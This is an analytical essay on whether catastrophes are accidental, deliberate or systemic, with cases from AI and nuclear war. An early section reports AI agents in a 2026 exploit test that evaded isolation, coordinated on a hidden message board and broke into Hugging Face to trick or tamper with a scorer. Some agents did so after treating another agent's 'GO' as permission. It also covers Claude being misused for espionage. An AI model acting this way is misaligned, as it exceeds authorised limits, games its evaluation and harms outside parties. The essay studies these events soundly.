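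The distinction between an agent that cancels Carlos's booking on purpose and one that cancels it by mistake still matters in practice, because an agent that pursues a harmful course can look for gaps in the safeguards, whether or not it has anything like a human desire. Oil can protect a lock from rust, but a burglar will look for whichever part of the door the owner forgot. Engineers who plan only for random failures will therefore underestimate such an agent.

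The simplest solution is to say whose intent we mean whenever we call a harm accidental or deliberate. We can say that neither the user nor the developer wanted the harm but the system pursued it, without settling whether the system wanted anything.

### Bob and the business adviser

Even when the parties are named, a harm can depend on several of them at once. In *Misalignment and misuse*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2020) imagined an AI system that gives companies excellent strategic advice. Its actual goal is for certain businesses to succeed in name, and over centuries such systems gather all the world's resources for that purpose, leaving a worthless future. Bob, who owns a struggling business, suspects where this is heading but buys the system anyway because it will change his life now.

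Grace asks whether the result is misuse, misalignment or an accident. She defines misuse as bad outcomes that the people involved wanted, misalignment as bad outcomes that the AI wanted and its creators did not, and an accident as an outcome that happened through error and that those in power did not want. The outcome reflects the system's strange values, which suggests misalignment. But Bob knowingly accepted it, which sounds like misuse to her. It could also be an accident, since the technology's makers or the legislators may have left the decision to Bob by mistake. She concludes that Bob and the system chose the outcome together and that neither could have produced it alone. She thinks this is a natural way for an economy to destroy the future.

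Two distinctions from earlier debates make the case less puzzling. The worthless future is a foreseen side effect of Bob's purchase, like the pollution that Knobe's chairman didn't care about, because Bob expects it but doesn't want it as an end or a means. Bob also fails the one-agent test, because if he turned the system down, his competitors would probably buy it and the future would be much the same. Grace's three labels leave out the systemic class, which seems to fit the buyers better than any of the three.

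Her main point still holds. The systemic class explains why so many people like Bob buy the system, but not why the system gathers resources for a pointless goal. A harmless adviser sold to the same eager customers would not have ruined anything. Each explanation covers something the other leaves out, and it would make no sense to divide the outcome into percentages of misuse and misalignment.

It is harder to say how often real cases will look like this. Grace stipulates that Bob chooses knowingly, and she presents the scenario as likely but gives no evidence for its details. The break-in at Hugging Face is less clear-cut than her example, but investigators have the agents' written reasoning.

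### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could attack software. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. In ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a program set up for the purpose and retrieve a piece of data as proof.

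Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any of its models. OpenAI meant to keep the agents separate from each other and off the internet, but they improvised a message board and found ways to get online. Those 198 tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed on the board.

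The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's two accounts.

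| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training begin to leave each other messages, and late in the month an internal team notices one doing so |
| 27 June | A security alarm leads staff to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity crashes an internal service. OpenAI repairs it and resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
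| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the incident to its own agents |

The damage was far smaller than a catastrophe. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private collections of code and obtained a limited amount of private data. But like the flash crash, the incident left detailed records, and its class depends heavily on the causal level examined.

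| Where one looks | What one finds | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' actions | They break into another company's systems as a means to a better test result | Deliberate if an AI system's aims count, otherwise accidental |
| The company's intentions | OpenAI wants its models to attack test programs, and nothing else | Accidental |
| The company's safeguards | Some protections are off, and warnings do not reach the right people | Accidental, but perhaps somebody's fault |
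| Competition between developers | Pressure to develop more capable agents quickly | Systemic, if it contributed |

### What the agents knew

METR reported that agents had recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined anyway. A month earlier, in late July, Fortune (2026) had written that the agents might not even have considered their work cheating, and had quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things".

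The agents' reasons were mostly about the test. They had quickly found a way to produce the answers without doing the tasks, but they believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had got them. According to Ryan Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online. In both accounts, the break-in was a way to pass the test. It was also unnecessary, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents got their answers and would have accepted the ones they already had.

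If we treated the agents as people, we would say they intended the break-in but had no particular wish to hurt Hugging Face, much like a burglar who breaks into an office to copy an exam paper. Shah and colleagues would presumably call this misalignment, since the agents acted against their developer's intent and showed some awareness of doing so.

The agents behaved in different ways. OpenAI quotes one that saw what was happening on the message board and concluded, "clearly unethical. We won't." Others tried to stop the transfer of private data. Another hesitated to run commands on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorised "real infrastructure harm". Then a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant agent treated this as permission, although no human had given any.

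This suggests a systemic cause among the agents themselves. Some refused, and the attack went ahead without them. METR found that of 533 agents already using the message board, more than 90 per cent soon joined. Removing one ordinary participant would have changed very little. Removing the agent that found the first way in might have mattered more, because hundreds of others turned to Hugging Face only after its method appeared on the board. Nobody has rerun the test without that agent. The board was also an important cause because it let the agents do things that METR thinks a single agent of similar ability could not have done, even if it had run for a very long time. Slattery and colleagues found risks from interactions between AI systems in only 7 per cent of the frameworks they reviewed.

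The evidence about the agents' reasons is unusually rich but has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI tools they describe as often unreliable. They could not question the main model. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions was lost apart from the omissions it notes. It is also uncertain how far an AI model's written reasoning reflects what produces its behaviour. But the agents wrote about the scorer so often, and their actions fitted what they wrote so well, that it is hard to believe they had simply made a mistake about which computers they were allowed to attack.

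### What the company wanted and knew

At the company's level, the attack looks like an accident, and Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) describes it as one. OpenAI's technical report describes the models' actions as unintended, and nothing in either investigation suggests otherwise. The company had asked the models to break into software, but only the software in the test. As with the officer who fires because of a false alarm, the answer to "was it deliberate?" depends on whether we are describing hacking in general or this particular hack.

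Some of OpenAI's deliberate choices contributed. It ran the test without the protections it gives its customers, to measure what the models could do at full strength. It had also trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. These qualities were useful in themselves, but OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for succeeding by forbidden means. Such behaviour became more common as training went on.

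Under Hart and Honoré's rule for tracing causes in law, the tracing stops at a free, deliberate and informed act. Few people would want to stop at an AI agent, however well informed it was, because identifiable people had shaped its aims a few weeks earlier and could have shaped them differently. One step further back, a cause that looks deliberate has an accidental cause. OpenAI wanted an agent that did not give up, but some of the agents it got kept going when they should have stopped.

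The safeguards raise the question of fault. OpenAI says that one of its monitoring systems, had it been running on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the instructions and software used in its products can reduce a model's tendency to attack forbidden systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. These estimates come from the company's own later experiments, and METR's investigation did not cover the safeguards.

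The warnings matter more for deciding between bad luck and carelessness. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. The technical report supports this account. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test and to agents using an improvised message board. But when the leaders of the security response dealt with the crash a week later, they did not know about the board or realise why it mattered.

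Recklessness requires someone to be aware of a risk and disregard it, but here one part of the company was aware of the risk and another decided to resume. Whether "OpenAI knew" depends on whether we mean the whole company or the people who restarted the tests. Negligence would be the better word if the leaders should have known, but whether they should have depends on what a careful developer would have done, which neither report tries to settle. Uber's managers had similar trouble with a risk that some of their colleagues already understood.

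CyberScoop (2026) summarised OpenAI's findings as "a systemic failure of alignment and security". "Systemic" seems to mean that the failure ran through the whole organisation. Such a failure can also have a systemic cause, for instance if the company's rules about reporting warnings made it likely that any member of staff would have failed to act on this one. OpenAI partly accepts this, since it has made new rules about when staff must raise an alarm and who can stop a test. But one person might also have prevented a great deal of harm by stopping the test on 27 June. We don't know, because the agents had already learned the behaviour in training, and stopping one test would not have changed that.

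### Did competition cause it?

Of the causal levels, competition has the least evidence. Rivals may have forced OpenAI to train powerful agents before it knew how to contain them, but neither of OpenAI's accounts names competitive pressure as a cause, and METR and Redwood agreed to look only at the agents' behaviour. OpenAI has reason not to say that it was in a hurry, so its silence is only weak evidence that competition played no part. Still, an investigator cannot make up for missing evidence by assuming that every company in a race behaves as the prisoner's dilemma predicts.

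OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar capabilities soon. If so, stopping one company would not remove the danger for long, and the wider risk would be systemic even if competition had nothing to do with the events of July. But after the incident, OpenAI paused part of the training of the models it meant to release, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and moved staff to safety work. It says this delayed its research and cost a lot. A company that can do that after an attack could probably have done some of it before, so OpenAI still had some choice despite the competition.

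The reports don't include the evidence about particular decisions needed to show that competition caused the attack, such as a message in which a manager refuses to extend the monitoring because a rival is about to release a model.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Another break-in shows how much the class can depend on people's intentions when the AI does similar work. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that hackers had used Claude to spy on businesses and governments. It believed with high confidence that the hackers worked for the Chinese state. They targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people chose the targets and made a handful of important decisions.

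Here people wanted the harm, so the cause was deliberate and would count as misuse or malicious use under every scheme in the first table. Claude was more like Anscombe's man at the pump who doesn't know about the poison, because the hackers had falsely presented the work to it as a legitimate security test. Roughly the reverse was true in the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents recorded that they were doing something forbidden and no person wanted them to do it.

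How much of the work an AI system does is a poor guide to whether the harm was accidental, deliberate or systemic. A hired burglar may do nearly all the work of a burglary, but the person who hired him is still responsible. The victim can't always tell the classes apart either, because an intruder working for a foreign government may leave much the same traces as one trying to pass a test. When Hugging Face announced its incident on 16 July, OpenAI had not yet realised that its agents were responsible.

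The espionage campaign also has causes at other levels. Anthropic did not want it and had safeguards meant to prevent it, so the company's part was a failure it could have foreseen. Rivalry between states gives many governments a reason to spy, whoever works for them. But the result of the one-agent test is clearer here than it was for the agents of July 2026, because without this group there would have been no such campaign, although another might have come later. Most of what is publicly known comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in how people saw its product, so the attribution and the estimate of the AI's share deserve some caution.

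### "Systemic risk" in European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses "systemic risk" in yet another sense. It applies the term to risks from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The risk must significantly affect the EU's market, because of the model's reach or its effects on things such as health, safety and fundamental rights, and it must be able to spread widely through the products that use the model. The Act presumes that a model is advanced enough if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though the developer can argue otherwise.

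This definition depends on how large a harm could be and what kind of model is involved, not on whether anyone intended the harm. The Act's preamble mentions both intentional misuse and unintended problems of control. The accompanying 2025 code of practice lists four systemic risks for developers to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

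A terrorist who uses a very capable model to design a pathogen therefore poses a systemic risk in European law, although the cause is deliberate. A larger version of the agents' attack on Hugging Face would raise two of the four risks at once. Conversely, suppose a hundred small firms race to sell cheap, badly tested AI systems, each built on its own modest model. The race is a systemic cause of whatever goes wrong, because any firm that slowed down would lose its customers to the others. But if none of the models is among the most capable, the harm falls outside the Act's definition of systemic risk, however many people it affects.

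## Which causal level should prevention act on?

People can usually prevent a catastrophe at more than one causal level. The war imagined after the Soviet alarm of 1983 would not happen if the sensors were perfect, if the two countries trusted each other, or if their leaders refused to fire on a warning alone. The practical rule for tracing causes is to look for changes that lower the risk, and we can compare those changes with a simple model.

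### A model of war by false alarm

Suppose, with imaginary numbers, that two nuclear powers are watching each other for signs of an attack:

- Serious false alarms occur 0.2 times a year, or once in five years on average.
- The two countries are in a crisis 10 per cent of the time.
- Leaders believe 5 per cent of the alarms that come in a crisis and 0.1 per cent of the others.
- If they believe an alarm, there is a 30 per cent chance that they launch.

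The chance that leaders believe any given alarm is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.001, which is 0.59 per cent. The yearly risk of war is therefore 0.2 × 0.0059 × 0.3 = 0.0354 per cent, or about one war every 2,800 years.

| Change | Yearly risk | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0354% | – |
| No more false alarms | 0 | 100% |
| Chance of launch falls from 30% to 3% | 0.0035% | 90% |
| No more crises | 0.0060% | 83% |
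| A tenth fewer false alarms | 0.0319% | 10% |
| A tenth less time in crisis | 0.0325% | 8% |

The alarm is an accidental cause, the crisis is largely systemic, and the launch is deliberate in the sense that the leaders mean to destroy their targets. If we measure each cause's share by how much of the risk its remedy removes, the accidental share is 100 per cent, the deliberate share is 90 per cent and the systemic share is 83 per cent. These shares add up to 273 per cent because most of the wars that one remedy would prevent, the others would prevent too.

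If we shrank the shares to add up to 100, the result would depend on how finely we divided the causes. With the false alarm counted as one cause, the war would be 37 per cent accidental. But we could also count the alarm as two causes, sunlight on a cloud and a sensor that registers it as a missile, since removing either would prevent the alarm. The accidental share would then rise to 54 per cent, although the danger would be the same.

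There is therefore no unique answer to whether such a war is "mostly" accidental. But we can calculate how much a particular change would reduce the risk, at least within the model, if we specify what else has changed. For example, if the chance of a launch has already fallen to 3 per cent, ending crises removes only another 8 per cent of the original risk.

Nobody can realistically end false alarms or crises, so the last two rows may be the most useful. In this model, similar proportional improvements do roughly equal good at every level, so the choice depends mainly on which improvement is cheapest and easiest.

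### Degree of responsibility

A formal theory of causation might offer a better way to rank the causes. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before changing that cause would change the outcome.

If a candidate wins a vote 6 to 5, each supporter has a degree of responsibility of 1, because any one of them could have reversed the result. If she wins 11 to 0, five other supporters would have to switch sides before one person's vote could reverse the result, so each has a degree of 1/6.

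Suppose the war in the model happened during a crisis, and the leaders would have dismissed the alarm at a calmer time. There would have been no war if any one of the alarm, the crisis, the leaders' belor their order had been missing. N is therefore 0 for all four, so each scores 1, as does every other necessary link in the chain, however far back it lies. The measure should score them equally, because *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes it as a degree of necessity, and all four links were necessary.

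The measure does distinguish between causes that act side by side. If two false alarms had come at once, and either would have been enough, each would score 1/2. In a vote of 1,001 to 0, each supporter scores only 1/501. Each participant in a systemic catastrophe may likewise make very little difference. People seem to reason in a similar way. In experiments described in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Gerstenberg and Lagnado found that the measure predicted people's judgments of responsibility within a group better than a simple test of whether one person's action had changed the result.

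However, the measure leaves out too much to guide prevention. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) explains that it takes all the relevant facts as known. A yearly cause and a once-a-century cause can therefore both score 1, and so can a cause that is cheap to remove and one that nobody can remove. Chockler and Halpern also deliberately leave out intentions, so a saboteur and a careless engineer can have the same score.

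Their second measure, the degree of blame, does use probabilities. It is the degree of responsibility a person should expect an action to have, given what he knows or ought to know. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and none knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. The degree of blame helps in judging a marksman's decision to shoot, but someone choosing between better sensors and a calmer foreign policy still needs to know how much each would lower the risk.

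### Estimates for the United States and Russia

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) presents a much more detailed model of a war between the United States and Russia started by a false alarm. It uses a fault tree and treats false alarms as random events with a constant average rate.

The model follows the American procedure. If one type of sensor detects a possible attack, officers hold a Missile Display Conference. If a second type confirms it, they hold a Threat Assessment Conference. If they are confident enough that the attack is real, they hold a Missile Attack Conference, at which the president decides whether to launch. Between 1977 and 1983 there were 43 to 255 display conferences a year, but never more than two threat assessment conferences in a year. There is no public record of an attack conference taking place in the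 United States.

Since nobody knows the other inputs precisely, Barrett and colleagues gave each a range and ran the model 10,000 times with different values. In one version of the model, leaders might launch after a false alarm at any time, and in the other, only in a crisis.

| Yearly risk | Launch possible at any time | Launch possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
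| 90 per cent range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

In the first version, crises account for about half of the risk, although under its inputs the two countries spend an average of only about 14 hours a year in crisis. One reason is that during a crisis, a signal from a single sensor can count as a serious warning if officers cannot explain it in time, and there are well over a hundred such signals in an average year.

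Barrett and colleagues then tested two ways of lowering the risk. One is for each country to keep its missile submarines far from the other's coast. A missile fired from nearby can leave leaders practically no time to decide, so greater distance gives officers a chance to discover that an alarm is false. The other, which Podvig had suggested, is to keep nuclear forces on lower alert part of the time, so that a false alarm then does not lead to a launch. The table gives the median yearly risk in the version where leaders might launch at any time.

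| Measure | One country adopts it | Both adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Submarines stay far away | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Lower alert half the time | 0.7% | 0.5% |

Neither measure reduces the number of false alarms. When the researchers reduced that number, the risk fell less than they might have expected. This is mainly a result of their statistics, because fewer past alarms that came to nothing means less evidence that officers can tell a false alarm from an attack. But the effect could also be partly real, since Soviet officers were used to bad warnings, and officers who rarely saw one might be more likely to believe it.

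The absolute figures deserve little confidence. There is hardly any evidence about one of the most important inputs, the chance that leaders launch when they seem to be under attack. Barrett and colleagues found no relevant case during a crisis, so in their *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) they treat every probability from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. For calmer times they found one case, in 1995, when Russian leaders mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for a possible attack and decided not to respond. From this single case, their formula gives an average chance of a launch of one in three. They also assumed that the Russian system works much like the American one, whereas Podvig thinks Soviet leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions before launching.

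The historical record hardly narrows the range of estimates. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without such a war would count against an estimate above 8 per cent a year. But if the risk had been 2 per cent a year, the chance of no such war in those years would still have been 47 per cent.

The comparisons between measures are more reliable. If both countries are on lower alert half the time, about half of all false alarms will occur when they cannot lead to a launch, whatever the total risk is.

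### Fourteen routes to war

War by false alarm between two countries is only part of the danger. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, describe 14 ways in which a nuclear war could start between any states that have the weapons:

- In six, a state knows that it is not under nuclear attack but strikes first. The strike grows out of a direct war, a proxy war or a crisis, and in each case the escalation can be intentional or inadvertent.
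- In four, a nuclear weapon explodes and a state mistakes this for an attack by another state. The explosion may be unauthorised, the work of a group that built its own weapon, or an accident at home or abroad.
- In four, a state responds to a false alarm. The source may be a military exercise, a non-military event such as a scientific rocket, human error or a technical glitch.

The risk from a scenario is the product of the likelihoods of its steps, such as the alarm, the belief and the launch in the simple model, while the total risk is the sum of the risks from each scenario. If technical glitches cause war at a rate of 0.01 per cent a year and exercises at 0.02 per cent, glitches account for a third of the combined risk and exercises for two-thirds. The risk can therefore be divided between glitches and exercises, but not between the alarm and the crisis.

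Real scenarios are less separate than this. Baum and colleagues point out that high tension makes several of them more likely at once. They also describe the war in Ukraine, as it stood in 2018, as mainly a proxy war for Russia but mainly a crisis for the United States.

They list 60 historical incidents but do not estimate any probabilities, because they think this would take considerable guesswork. They also leave open how close each incident came to war, since experts disagree about it. They illustrate the method with Martin Hellman's 2008 model of a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis. Hellman estimated 0.06 dangerous events a year, a third of which would become a major crisis. He put the chance that someone would then use a nuclear weapon, and the chance that this would lead to full-scale war, at 10 to 50 per cent each. Multiplying these figures gives a yearly risk of about 0.02 to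 0.5 per cent, a 25-fold range that comes from only two uncertain steps.

The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), a study ordered by the US Congress, contains similar warnings. Nuclear war and nuclear terrorism are so rare that analysts have little direct evidence about either. For some questions they have only expert opinion, which may be biased. Adversaries, unlike machine parts, also adapt to what a government does. The committee listed seven classes of nuclear war, including accidental, unauthorised and "misinformed" war, but noted that they overlap. It is also unclear how useful an estimate of the total risk would be for policy. The National Academies conclude that relative risks may be more useful than absolute ones for choosing between options, and easier to explain.

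### Remedies for each class

One reason for classifying catastrophes is that each class has its usual remedies.

| Class | Usual remedy | Nuclear example | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Safer design and better training | A second type of sensor to check the first | Extra devices can interact in unexpected ways |
| Deliberate | Deterrence and limits on access | The threat of retaliation, and guards around uranium | An attacker may not fear punishment, or may already work inside |
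| Systemic | Agreements that change everyone's incentives | Arms control with inspections | States may refuse or cheat |

Limits on access, for example, have worked well against terrorists. According to the National Academies, the difficulty of obtaining nuclear material remains one of the most effective barriers to nuclear terrorism.

The best remedy can still vary within a class. Baum and colleagues suggest preventing false alarms by avoiding provocative exercises when tensions are high. They connect human error with training and morale, and technical glitches with equipment purchasing. None of these measures would do much about a scientific rocket that looks like a missile. They see better monitoring as the only remedy for that.

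The usual remedy for one class of danger can also fail because of a problem of another class. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters broke through three alarmed fences at Y-12, a nuclear site in Tennessee. They hammered on a building that holds enough highly enriched uranium for thousands of bombs before a single guard stopped them. The National Academies report that the site had tried to save money by combining a new alarm system with the old one, which produced about ten times as many false alarms as before. The break-in was deliberate, but fixing the false alarms might have stopped it sooner. NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, urges governments to protect their warning systems from cyberattacks. An attacker could deliberately cause a false alarm, which better operator training might not prevent.

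The most effective remedy may belong to a different class from the cause. In the model by Barrett and colleagues, most of the risk begins with accidental alarms, but keeping submarines further away, which is a change in how states deploy their forces, removes about two-thirds of the risk. In March 2022 a technical malfunction during maintenance launched an Indian missile into Pakistan. A reliable way to explain such a mistake quickly might do as much to prevent a war as better maintenance, because the two countries have little communication and few agreements for managing their conflict.

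### The always/never dilemma

Some remedies conflict. A fire door must always open for people escaping a fire and should never open for a burglar. A stronger lock may keep the burglar out but trap someone inside.

In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver described a similar "always/never dilemma" for nuclear weapons. A country that relies on deterrence wants its weapons to always work when its leaders order their use and never go off otherwise.

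Locks that open only with a code can stop a pilot or a thief from using a weapon without permission. But if an enemy's first strike kills the people who have the codes, the survivors may be unable to retaliate, and an enemy who expects this has more reason to strike. Leaders can reduce that danger by allowing officers to launch on their own authority, but the National Academies point out that this increases the risk of an unauthorised war.

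Code locks would make no difference in the false-alarm model, because the leaders who order the launch have the codes. A compulsory delay would help by giving everyone time to discover the mistake. But a delay, like a lock, may allow an attack to destroy the weapons before they can launch.

Suppose a delay cuts the chance of a launch in the model from 30 to 3 per cent. This lowers the yearly risk of war by about 0.032 percentage points, or about one war in 3,100 years. The delay does more harm than good if it raises the yearly risk of a deliberate attack by more than that, assuming that the two kinds of war would be equally bad. A government that counts only false alarms will miss any such increase. Nobody can measure so small a change, so the decision depends on a judgement about how deterrence works.

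Experts disagree about how much security a country loses by lowering its alert level. Baum and colleagues treat the alert level as a trade-off between the risk of an attack and the risk of an accidental launch. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016), argued that the option to launch quickly did not appreciably benefit national security. That view is easier to accept for a country with submarines that can survive a first strike, because it can retaliate even if it loses its land-based missiles. The choice is much harder for a country with a few missiles in places its enemy knows about.

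Podvig's part-time alert tries to avoid the dilemma by changing the alert level secretly, so that an attacker could never be sure the weapons were not ready. But if one side learned to detect the other's alert level, it would know when to strike. Barrett and colleagues therefore want further analysis of how their two measures would affect other risks, including intentional war, before anyone recommends them.

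### Looking beyond the first cause

Most of these remedies are meant to stop a catastrophe from starting, as is the 2020 grid of extinction risks. Two classifications from 2018 put less weight on the initial cause.

Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018), in *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, sort catastrophes by which critical system fails, how the harm spreads around the world, and why people fail to prevent or limit it. A large nuclear war, a volcanic eruption and an asteroid impact have different causes, but each could put enough smoke or dust into the atmosphere to ruin harvests for years. This scheme classifies all three as threats to the food supply that spread through the atmosphere, so they may share remedies, such as food reserves or crops that need less light.

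The causal level examined can change which remedy looks best. Suppose that accidental wars, deliberate wars and volcanic eruptions each have a 0.05 per cent chance a year of causing a global famine. Preventing every accidental war would remove a third of the famine risk, while a food reserve that prevented half of the famines would remove half of it, without anyone having to predict which cause would come first.

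But the scheme makes intention much less prominent. An enemy, unlike an eruption, might target the food reserve. A reserve also cannot help people who die in the explosions, so it is a poor substitute for preventing the war. The problem of causal level returns when we ask why people failed to limit the harm. Avin and colleagues sort these failures by scale, from individuals to institutions and beyond, but one failure may fit at several scales. If there is no food reserve, perhaps an official forgot to order it, his ministry had no money for it, or every government left it to the others.

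*Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2018) uses a distinction from disaster research. A hazard is the thing that can do harm, vulnerability is how easily it harms people, and exposure is whether they are in its way. The paper argues that researchers concentrate too much on spectacular hazards, and that catastrophe could also result from a combination of ordinary weaknesses and shocks, none of which looks catastrophic by itself.

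The gas leak at Bhopal shows the advantage of this approach. The hazard was the gas, people were exposed because they lived next to the plant, and the lack of an emergency plan made them vulnerable. A good warning system would have saved lives no matter how the water that caused the leak got into the tank.

The disadvantage is that almost anything can count as a vulnerability. Poverty, distrust of officials and long supply chains all make a society easier to harm. A government cannot fix all of them, and the typology does not show which to fix first. Setting priorities still requires estimating how much each change would lower the risk, as in the false-alarm model.

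Some hazards also leave very little room to reduce vulnerability. Nobody can make a city robust against a direct hit by a hydrogen bomb, so prevention has to act earlier in the causal chain. Reducing vulnerability can also make the hazard worse. If a government builds shelters for its whole population, its rival may suspect that it is preparing to start a war and decide to strike before the shelters are ready.
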